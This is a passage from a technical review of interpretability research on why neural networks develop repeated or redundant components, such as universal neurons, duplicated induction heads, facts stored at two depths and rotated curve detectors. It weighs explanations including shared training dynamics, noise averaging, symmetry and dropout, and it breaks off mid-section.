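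In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) tested whether such differences matter to the rest of the network. They fed the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers, through a small trainable layer that could only recombine the channels. Joining networks with different initial weights raised the error by at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining an untrained network to a trained one worked much worse, so the connecting layer was not simply learning the task. The test shows that the later layers can use either network's information, but not that the two networks contain matching neurons.

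In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed more broadly that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in four vision architectures. Both also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal", and they pointed out that matching neurons by correlation can mislead, because detectors for different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, can respond to many of the same images. A better test would compare the weights that connect matching features over several layers.

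### A task with known solutions

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, chose group composition, a task whose possible solutions they could list in advance. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as S₅. The network receives two operations, a and b, and must output the single operation ab that has the same effect as the two combined.

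One way to solve this is to give each operation a matrix ρ(a), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and each group has a limited number of basic ones. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the diagonal entries of that matrix. The score is highest when c = ab.

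Addition on a 12-hour clock is a simple case. Each hour becomes a rotation by 30k degrees, where the whole number k identifies the representation, and answer c to the sum a + b scores 2 cos(30k(a + b − c)°). For 9 + 5, the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, it scores 2.00 and the wrong answer 3 scores 1.73. With k = 5, the scores are 2.00 and −1.73. A network that uses both representations adds the scores, so the right answer gets 4 and the wrong one gets 0. The two circuits do the same job with different matrices, and using both separates the right answer more clearly from the wrong one.

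Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each (a seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, including its initial weights), and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But the networks differed in the representations they learned. In 50 further runs on S₅, most networks learned two representations, some learned more, and which ones they learned varied between seeds. The simplest representation, which only records whether a rearrangement is odd or even, usually came first. Networks also learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another that would have performed better for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a type of solution, and against strong universality, in which they share the particular features and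 circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, reverse-engineered networks trained on the permutation groups S₅ and S₆ and described a different algorithm, which breaks the problem down using smaller groups contained in the full one. Both teams found that networks converge on one kind of solution, but they disagree about what it is. Whether two circuits count as the same therefore depends partly on how researchers describe them.

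*Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) goes furthest in arguing that the task determines the solution. It constructs the solution before training, using only the group's multiplication table and how the group rearranges the inputs. This strongly supports convergence on this task, but few tasks have such exact structure.

These networks also show why many neurons can share a role without being copies. In one S₅ network, 119 of the 128 hidden neurons served the same four-dimensional representation. Multiplying two of its 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 separate products, and a ReLU neuron can't compute even one of them exactly, so the network may need many more neurons than the 16 entries in each matrix.

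### Neurons that recur in language models

Language models share far fewer individual neurons than these results might suggest. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. Because the best match among thousands of candidates can look good by chance, they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

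In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Most universal neurons had simple roles, such as responding to one word, a particular letter or a comma in the previous position. Their closest matches in the other models tended to be at a similar depth.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models during training. Universal neurons appeared early and steadily increased in number. More than 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the loss, so they are not accidental matches. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines the same question for attention heads.

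Recurrence across models is also linked to duplication within one. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the start of the text. GPT-2 Small, which had the largest share of universal neurons, also had the most similar weights among its own neurons. Separate discovery could explain this, since a feature that the data strongly favour should appear repeatedly across and within models. Shared dynamics could explain it too, because several neurons in one layer would also converge on such a feature. Gurnee and colleagues found few exact duplicates in the weights and did not settle the cause.

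### Convergent representations

Other researchers compare whole layers. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when one processes images and another text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence was an artifact of the measurements.

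Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and this chance level rises as layers get wider relative to the number of test inputs. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Increasing the depth of both models from 12 layers to 48 raises the number of pairs from 144 to 2,304.

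Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs, so that its activity no longer corresponded to the other's, and measuring how high the scores still went. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still tended to agree on which inputs were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) replies that agreement about relations between inputs extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but weakens as the measure requires closer agreement on distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the choice of test data probably affects the results. This evidence concerns how models arrange their inputs, so it bears only indirectly on whether they contain the same parts.

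Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, searched the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 for patterns that repeat at regular intervals along the number line. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out in transformers, several other kinds of language model and older word embeddings. They also stood out in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the original frequencies, a transformer trained on the altered text still developed the patterns.

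The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). The transformer scored 85, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent model, scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed at chance even though it was trained on the same text and had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer. The transformer trained on randomly replaced numbers also fell to chance. Similar patterns can therefore come straight from the data, and they are weak evidence that two models have learned the same usable structure.

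Fu and colleagues found that models can learn the usable structure either from ordinary text, where numbers occur alongside words and other numbers, or from addition problems whose numbers span several tokens. This is better evidence for separate discovery than a similar result from another seed on the same data would be, because the training signals differ.

### Branch specialisation

Some vision networks divide a layer into branches that cannot exchange information until a later layer joins them. AlexNet's first two layers have two branches because its designers trained it on two processors. One branch develops black-and-white edge and stripe detectors, while the other develops detectors for broad areas of colour. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, when the first layers of other architectures are split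 in two, and when the training images show places instead of objects.

InceptionV1, a later image classifier, has a clearer example deeper in the network. Its layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, of which 96 belong to a branch with 5 × 5 filters. All 30 of the layer's curve-related features are in that branch. If each feature had an independent one-in-five chance of landing there, the probability would be

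(96/480)³⁰ = 0.2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻²¹.

Voss and colleagues put the chance at less than 10⁻²⁰. In the previous layer, mixed3a, all nine detectors that separate colour from black and white are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The same calculation puts the chance of this at about 7 × 10⁻⁹.

These figures rule out random placement, but the cause is unclear. Filter size may contribute, because the 5 × 5 filters cover a larger area than the filters in neighbouring branches, which might make them better suited to curves. But it can't explain the pattern alone. Voss and colleagues point out that the two layers contain fairly similar features, yet the 5 × 5 branch in mixed3a has no curves and the one in mixed3b has no colour detectors. Filter size isn't a confounding factor in AlexNet, where both branches use filters of the same size.

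Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. If the first half of a branch happens to contain a few curve features, its second half can more easily build on curves. Training is then more likely to add curve features to the first half. They present this as an intuition and do not test it directly.

"Branch Specialization" tested whether features divide into the same groups without branches. It applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches, to find the main patterns in which neurons connect strongly to which. The largest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next appeared to separate fine detail from coarse. Both appeared whether the network was trained on objects or places. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by level of detail.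 A small network with four branches did roughly that, with two mostly black-and-white branches and two colour branches, each pair tuned to different levels of detail. The branches seem to reveal a division that the features would form anyway.

Branch specialisation is good evidence that separate networks arrive at the same organisation. Within each network, however, the branches learn different functions, so they are not copies of each other. Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, studied identically structured branches whose outputs are added together. With 16 such branches trained on small images, some specialised in particular classes, others had almost no output, and there was little correlation between the branches' outputs. In a toy problem with four training points, adding branches mostly increased the number of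 inactive ones and barely changed the number of active ones.

### Copies at different depths

The argument from separate networks is most useful within a single network when the copies are in different layers, where they receive different inputs and error signals. Write gₗ for how the loss would respond to a small change in the residual stream just after layer l. The signals in layers 4 and 15 are related by

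g₄ = (I + J₅)ᵀ(I + J₆)ᵀ ⋯ (I + J₁₅)ᵀ g₁₅,

where Jₗ describes how layer l's output responds to its input. If each of the eleven layers in between enlarged the signal by 5%, it would be 71% larger at layer 4 than at layer 15. Exact symmetry therefore can't explain induction heads as far apart as those in Gemma-2-2B. A more natural explanation is that text contains repetition, and that an induction head reduces the loss at any of these depths.

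There is some direct evidence that a solution need not be tied to one depth. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), transformers trained on sequences of brackets normally relied on attention in layer 1, but one seed reached similar accuracy over long distances with attention in layer 0 instead. This is a single run, and the solution appeared in a different layer rather than in both.

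A difference in depth doesn't guarantee independence, though, because neighbouring layers may still be nearly interchangeable. Voss and colleagues note that layers that add their outputs to a running sum can act partly like parallel branches. They see such layers specialise mostly in very deep vision networks such as ResNet-152, possibly because exact depth matters less there.

Later layers can also inherit what earlier layers have learned. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) separated each layer's mixed activity into simpler features. The 5 × 5 branches of two successive layers, mixed4b and mixed4c, both contained features for animals in particular positions or facing a particular way. Bozoukov suggests that something like a copying connection links these features. If so, the later layer is partly passing on features from the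 earlier one, not learning them entirely on its own. Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full inventory, so it is unclear how common this is.

GPT-2 Small's five induction heads are similarly connected because they share a previous-token head, 4.11. Once that head formed, every later layer could use its output, which would have made induction easier to learn in several places at once. The five heads may have learned the last step separately, but they did not each have to learn the whole circuit.

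### From several networks to one

Networks trained on the same data share a cause, even if they never interact. This is consistent with the idea that the data produce the solution, but it limits what repeated runs can add, since 50 seeds on the same multiplication table test one task 50 times. Bansal and colleagues also stitched together networks trained on separate sets of images, so those networks can't have matched only because they had seen the same examples. But both sets came from the same distribution, so they still shared any regularities in it.

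The inference from separate networks to copies within one network is weaker. A separately trained network has to learn the whole task, while each part of a single network is trained on the error the other parts leave. Brokman and Gilboa show that summed branches share one error signal, just as the neurons in a layer do. If the target for an example is 1 and one branch already supplies 0.9, then with squared error another branch receives a tenth of the signal it would have received without the first. A solution that appears in every separately trained network may therefore appear only once in each, because after one part learns it, little error remains to train another part to do the same. If several parts learn at the same time, as the attention heads in Yüksel and colleagues' experiments did, the shared error can instead make them copies of each other. Recurrence across networks shows that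 a solution is easy to reach, which both explanations require.

Measuring how much the number of copies varies between seeds would be more informative. Suppose each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had the same independent chance of becoming an induction head, with an average of five per network. The standard deviation would be about 2.2, and roughly one network in 160 would have none. A much narrower spread would suggest that existing copies make further ones less likely, while a much wider spread would suggest that copies tend to form together. This calculation is only a rough guide, because heads in the first layer can't perform induction and the chance probably varies among the rest. A head like 4.11 could also widen the spread, even if each induction head learned its own step separately.

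## The case that copies are useful

A third explanation for copies is that the network performs better with several than with one. Copies could let it repeat a step at a later layer, average out noise, handle symmetries in the data, or keep working when dropout switches parts off. The other two explanations, shared training dynamics and separate discovery, could both produce copies that don't improve its performance.

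### Facts stored at two depths

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so information that first appears in layer 20 can't return to layer 5 while the model is predicting the same token. This matters for two-hop questions, where the answer to one lookup is the starting point of another. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, use the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find two facts in order:

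1. At the word "Imagine", early layers look up the performer, John Lennon, who is the bridge entity between the two facts.
2. Attention carries this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. Later layers look up John Lennon's spouse and produce "Yoko Ono".

If only the early layers store the fact about Lennon's spouse, step 3 fails, because those layers have already run by the time the model identifies Lennon. So the model needs a copy of the fact in its later layers too.

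Biran and colleagues tested six models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. To see which name a hidden state (the residual stream at one layer and position) represented, they inserted it into another prompt and let the model describe it. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge entity, which links the two facts, first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9. For questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts, they inserted a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one. Some choice of layers gave the right answer for up to 66% of these questions. This suggests that later layers often lack facts that earlier ones have, although the change also gives the model more layers to finish the computation.

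*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea under controlled conditions. An 8-layer transformer was trained on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities, along with two-hop questions built from 95% of those facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The model fitted its training data within about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about the 95%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them. This is an example of grokking, or generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data. The model had still not learned to combine facts from the 5% after 2 million steps.

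In the trained model, the layers up to layer 5 found the bridge entity and the layers above it looked up the second fact. Wang and colleagues concluded that the upper layers hold a copy of a fact only if some training question used it as the second hop. Storing two copies still takes less storage than memorising every answer. With 7.2 training questions for each fact in the 95%, a memorising network has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 answers, while a network with two copies of every fact stores at most 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the smaller solution, and increasing it made the model generalise sooner.

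In a control task, the model had to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the network needs only one copy of each fact. On this task the model did generalise to facts it had seen only on their own. Since both tasks use two facts, the need for a second copy comes from having to do the lookups in order.

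Wang and colleagues also made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four, so the later layers could use anything the early layers had learned. The model then began to answer questions about the 5%, though it learned these much more slowly than the other questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the same change. Without shared weights, accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second fact came from the 5%. With them, accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact came from the 5% and 84% when both facts did. On questions in ordinary language, the figures were 79% and 66%.

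Zhang and colleagues explain the original failure slightly differently. When a model trains on a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map reproduced this conversion almost perfectly. The upper layers are therefore not trained to look the fact up from a bridge entity. When the researchers trained the upper layers directly on this lookup, performance on the 5% improved substantially. Under either explanation, storing a fact in the lower layers does not make it usable in the upper ones.

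Storage capacity provides a separate test. In a dataset with N people and R types of relation between them, naming one person takes about log₂N bits. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, compare three ways to answer every two-hop question:

| Method | Bits needed | With 1,000 people and 17 relations |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | NR² log₂N | 2.88 million |
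| Store each fact twice | 2NR log₂N | 339,000 |
| Store each fact once and reuse it | NR log₂N | 169,000 |

Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers until they stopped improving and compared how much they had learned with an earlier estimate that transformers store about 2 bits per parameter. The results best fit the assumption that the models stored each fact twice. When the models wrote down the bridge entity before answering, the results better fit storing each fact once, because the written name re-enters the network at the first layer. The evidence is indirect, though. The models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts, and trained probes could not recover the bridge entity from their hidden states.

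Large language models often fail to acquire a usable second copy. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine invented facts learned separately during fine-tuning unless they could write out their reasoning. They had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that most models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, still scored close to chance on nearly the simplest possible two-hop question. Some designers avoid the need for a second copy by running the same layers more than once.

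The step-by-step account may not extend to longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the researchers could decode the final answer at the last word by layer 4.2 on average, but could not decode the first bridge entity at the subject's name until layer 5.6. The model may be guessing the answer from associations before it has worked through the chain. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions, where the case for stored copies is strongest.

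### Stacked retrieval heads

The same constraint applies to attention heads. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) extends the induction task from one step to several. In a three-step task, for example, the text contains the pairs C D, B C and A B and ends with A, and the model must follow the chain from A to D.

Muşat proves that a chain of D steps needs at least log₃(2D) layers, so three steps need at least two layers and five steps need at least three. The minimum grows slowly because all positions can gather information in parallel, so the stretch of the chain stored at one position can triple with each layer. The proof assumes that a position can attend to another only if the two already share some information.

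Muşat then trained a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer on four-step chains. After about 450 epochs of slow progress, an induction head appeared, using layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon used its result to take the next step, and heads in layers 23 and 24 extended the chain further. These heads perform similar lookups at different depths because each one needs the result of an earlier one. Some of the induction heads found at several depths in language models could be such stages. An ablation test with one-step repetition would not distinguish them from spare copies.

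However, networks sometimes use more heads than they need. Three 12-layer networks trained on three-step chains each used four heads when three would have been enough, and their circuits were very different apart from the first head.

### Averaging out noise

Copies can also make an estimate more reliable. Suppose n neurons each report the same signal s plus their own random error εᵢ, with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors are independent, the variance of the neurons' average is

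Var[(1/n) Σᵢ (s + εᵢ)] = (1/n²) · nσ² = σ²/n.

Sixteen such neurons cut the variance to a sixteenth and the typical error to a quarter. *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* (2024) applies the same reasoning to whole subnetworks with independent errors. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance becomes

σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ².

With σ² = 1, n = 16 and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.25, compared with 0.0625 for independent errors, and adding more copies can't bring it below 0.2. With ρ = 1, the copies make identical errors, so averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all. This benefit therefore applies only to copies that differ slightly, and it can't explain neurons that training has made exactly alike.

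Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found useful copies in image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, deleted the rest and measured the error without retraining. Above a certain size, a subset of w neurons did about as well as a complete network whose last layer had w neurons. The subset's error approached that of an average over many networks, and the remaining gap was proportional to 1/√w, as expected if the neurons' noise were independent.

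The smallest such subset had about 50 neurons for telling odd handwritten digits from even ones, 100 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has more classes. A layer of 512 neurons could therefore hold about ten of these groups for the digits and five for CIFAR-10, and the number grows in proportion to the layer's width. Each group could reconstruct the activity of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated. But the groups have no fixed members, because almost any large enough random subset works, as in the diffused redundancy described earlier.

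Doimo and colleagues found this redundancy only in networks that were trained with weight decay and made no errors on their training images. They did not find it in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even with 8,192 neurons in the last layer, four times the usual number. That network still misclassified about 8% of its training images, which suggests that it needed all its neurons for distinct features. Widening only the last layer of a narrow network did not produce the redundancy either.

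Layers may also average out errors. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) fitted the losses of about 200 Chinchilla models with separate terms for width, depth and dataset size. The depth term fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, with an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. If the loss rises with the square of the error, averaging independent estimates from similar layers would give an exponent of 1. In Pythia models, most middle layers changed the hidden state by similarly small amounts, and the changes were smaller in deeper models.

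This explanation is only probable, because toy networks that approximated a smooth path in small steps also had an exponent near 1 early in training. Successive updates in language models are only weakly correlated, which is evidence against a smooth path. But Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other, which doesn't fit simple averaging well either.

### Symmetries in images

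A vision network has a more direct use for repeated detectors, because curves appear in photographs at every angle. InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe as ten rotated copies of the same feature. If the ten are evenly spaced, turning an image by 36 degrees passes each detector's response on to the next detector. This property is called equivariance:

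f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where f(x) lists the detectors' responses to image x. On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right it reorders the responses. The network satisfies the equation only approximately.

A short calculation shows why symmetric data favour such families. Let w be a neuron's input weights, y the label the network should predict, and R a rotation. If rotated images are as common as the originals and have the same labels, then

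𝔼[y σ(w · x)] = 𝔼[y σ(Rw · Rx)] = 𝔼[y σ(Rw · x)].

The first step holds because rotating both the weights and the image leaves their product unchanged, and the second holds because the rotated images have the same distribution. The rotated detector Rw is therefore exactly as useful on its own as the original. The two detectors together cover more orientations than either does alone, so neither makes the other redundant.

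The connections between detectors repeat too. Each later curve detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. This pattern of weights rotates with the curve from one detector to the next. Olah and colleagues compare this to a computer program with the same function written out in full everywhere it is used. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that curve detectors built by hand from the same principles responded much like the learned ones across a range of curvatures and orientations.

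A network can repeat a circuit at different depths to detect the same shape at different sizes. InceptionV1 combines small curve detectors into a small circle detector in an early layer, then does the same with large curves and a large circle in a later one. In the middle layers, families of rotated detectors become less prominent, and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for dog heads facing left and right, become more common. This is probably because photographs often show dogs facing either way but seldom upside down.

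The best evidence that the symmetry matters comes from networks that have it built in. A fully connected network trained on images learns the same edge detector separately for many positions. A convolutional network applies one set of weights at every position, so it generally doesn't need to learn those copies, although it still learns rotated ones. Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which half the neurons automatically had 16 rotated versions. It developed many of the families found in InceptionV1, including detectors for curves, boundaries and oriented fur. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much such a design would improve performance.

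Natural families sometimes seem to be missing an orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) separated neurons' mixed activity, as Bozoukov did, and found additional curve detectors that fill earlier gaps. A network can evidently cover an orientation without a neuron dedicated to it.

### Dropout as a reward for spare parts

Dropout gives networks a reason to keep spares even when the data contain no symmetry. If it switches each neuron off with probability p, it usually multiplies the output of the others by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average unchanged. Suppose that n identical neurons each supply 1/n of an output of 1. Dropout then adds a variance of

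p / (n(1 − p)).

With p = 0.2, the variance is 0.25 for one neuron and 0.0625 for four. This variance adds to the expected squared error during training, so gradient descent can reduce the error by spreading the computation over more neurons. Unlike averaging out ordinary noise, this works even if the copies are identical, because dropout switches them off independently.

How much dropout favours spare attention heads depends on what it switches off. Removing a few of the numbers in a head's output leaves most of the head working. But if a head reads from only one position, as an induction head often does, removing its attention to that position can disable it.

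Dropout can't be the general explanation for copies, because they also appear in networks trained without it. Without dropout, Chinchilla still developed backups, Muşat's networks used more heads than they needed, and Doimo and colleagues found redundant groups. Dropout is probably one of several causes. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical language models with and without dropout and count the backup heads in each.

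### From a benefit to an origin

The main objection to all four explanations is that a benefit can explain why a network keeps a copy but not how the copy arose. Gradient descent follows only the current training loss, so a benefit can create a copy only if it reduces that loss while the copy is forming.

In the two-hop experiments, a second copy of the held-out 5% of facts would have let the model answer many more questions, but no training question rewarded storing it, and it never appeared. Muşat's networks, whatever their depth, also failed to learn the chains when the training target was only the final token. They succeeded when the target included the intermediate tokens, which rewarded each new head as it formed.

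The benefit of averaging out noise explains less about why copies form. Doimo and colleagues' redundant groups lower the error on new images, which isn't part of the training objective. The groups need weight decay to form, but weight decay doesn't simply favor duplicates. In a two-layer ReLU network, one neuron with an input weight of 2 and an output weight of 2 computes the same function as four neurons whose input and output weights are all 1, and the sum of squared weights is 8 either way. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that similar layers may result from the residual architecture, which would make averaging a side effect.

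The symmetry explanation is stronger because each rotated detector itself reduces the training loss. But it still relies on training dynamics to explain how neurons reach different orientations. The same objection applies to other benefits, such as faster learning with several heads.

Training could even work against copies that overlap completely, when they add nothing useful. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), an explicitly speculative note, suggests that when two circuits provide much the same information, the better one gradually reduces the gradient reaching the other, until the weaker circuit's neurons learn a different function. If that is common, a surplus copy would survive only where something such as dropout or noise leaves error for it to reduce, or where it has no better function to learn, as with the heads in Sagitova and colleagues' model.

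## Are the copies the same or only similar?

Explanations for copies differ on how alike they should be. If copies come from shared training dynamics, parts of one layer should do exactly the same thing unless something later separates them. Parts that learned a solution independently may reach the same result in slightly different ways. If copies exist to average out errors, they have to differ a little. Some may not be copies at all, because the test that grouped them was too coarse, which would leave less duplication to explain.

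The standard test for induction heads is too coarse to separate heads that respond to any repeated token from heads that need a longer match. The test repeats a block of 128 random tokens, and only the first token of the second block has a match of just one token. At every later position, at least two tokens in a row match, so both kinds of head pass.

### Long and short prefixes in GPT-2 Small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found such a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5, two of GPT-2 Small's induction heads. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few features, each ideally standing for one concept. They placed the outputs of the layer's twelve heads end to end in one long vector z and approximated it as

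z ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active it is and b is a constant. Each direction then splits into twelve pieces, one per head. Head k's share of feature i is the length of its piece divided by the total length of all twelve:

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖.

If head 5.1's piece is as long as the other eleven pieces combined, its share is 50%. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the highest share for each head. Head 5.1's features responded to text such as "ABC … AB", where two or more tokens match before the model predicts C.

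They then checked this without the autoencoder. On random sequences, they measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. Head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3 of its attention after a one-token match and more than 0.7 after longer matches. Head 5.5 already gave it about 0.7 after a one-token match. They also took longer matches from real training text and changed one token so that only the last token still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43.

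This is good evidence that the heads differ, since changing a single token nearly switched off one but not the other. But after a long match, both heads attend to the same token and raise its score, so they are still copies on those inputs. Head 5.5 handles short matches mostly alone. A second head for long matches could be useful, because a longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating itself. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that attention to a matching passage in Mistral-7B grows roughly exponentially with the length of the match, which fits this idea. That measurement pools all 1,024 heads, so it can't show whether different heads handle different lengths.

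Kissane and colleagues compared only two of the five induction heads, and they chose what to test by judging ten features per head. They also estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 Small's heads have several unrelated roles, so heads 5.1 and 5.5 may differ or overlap in ways nobody has checked.

Not every network divides the work this way. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) examines a two-layer model with two induction heads, and according to Kissane and colleagues, both heads use longer matches. In a replication published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Redwood Research found that many two-layer models have only one induction head. Replacing that head's attention with a simple rule based mainly on one-token matches recovered about 65% of the loss difference, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%. One head can evidently use both one-token and longer matches.

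Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer, so they could have started as copies and then diverged, but we can't tell from their final behaviour whether they did.

### The same attention with a different effect

Two heads can also attend to the same positions but produce different outputs. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), two of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary model lowered the correct token's score instead of raising it. In a variant trained differently, six of the ten did. Similarly, in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a measure based only on a head's attention was worse at finding the training examples that promote induction than one that included the head's output.

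Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, separated heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words. Their test transfers a head's output from a prompt with a repeated passage into a prompt without one. If the probability of the next random token rises, the head copies tokens. To find heads that copy words, they measured the probability of the token after the next one. A model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and a head that makes "ax" more likely before the model has produced "w" probably carries the whole word. When they ranked heads by each measure, the two rankings had little overlap.

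Ablation in Llama-2-7b confirmed the difference. Without its token-copying heads, the model could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate a list of words. Without its word-copying heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still repeat nonsense. Either group was enough for copying ordinary English words, so the two can substitute for each other on ordinary text even though they work differently. Biologists would call this degeneracy. The separation is not perfect, since head 11.2 seems to do some of both kinds of copying. The results for token-copying heads in Pythia-6.9b were also less clear.

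Many induction heads seem to overlap in function. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a built-in copying head. On repeated sequences of 128 random tokens, only 4 of their other heads acted as induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models copied better. So one built-in head can evidently do most of the copying that ordinary models spread over many heads. But this test doesn't distinguish long matches from short ones, so the heads it replaced may have been identical or may have handled matches of different lengths.

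### Circuits that look different but transfer

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat one mechanism as several. Automated methods search for a circuit by deciding which edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, to keep. If two searches keep different edges, researchers often conclude that the model uses two mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the tokens were.

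Each prompt contained five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. The researchers tested four bands of token frequency and a mixed control on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search method ACDC on three sets of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. ACDC starts with all of a model's edges, feeds each one a signal from a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the model's predictions barely change.

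In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the edges that appeared in either one, only slightly less than the figure of about 39% for circuits from the same band. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search. A greedy search would produce this variation when either of two edges is enough, because it removes one and then has to keep the other, and a small change in the prompts can reverse the choice.

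To see whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues began with a core of edges that appeared in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the edges' own condition).

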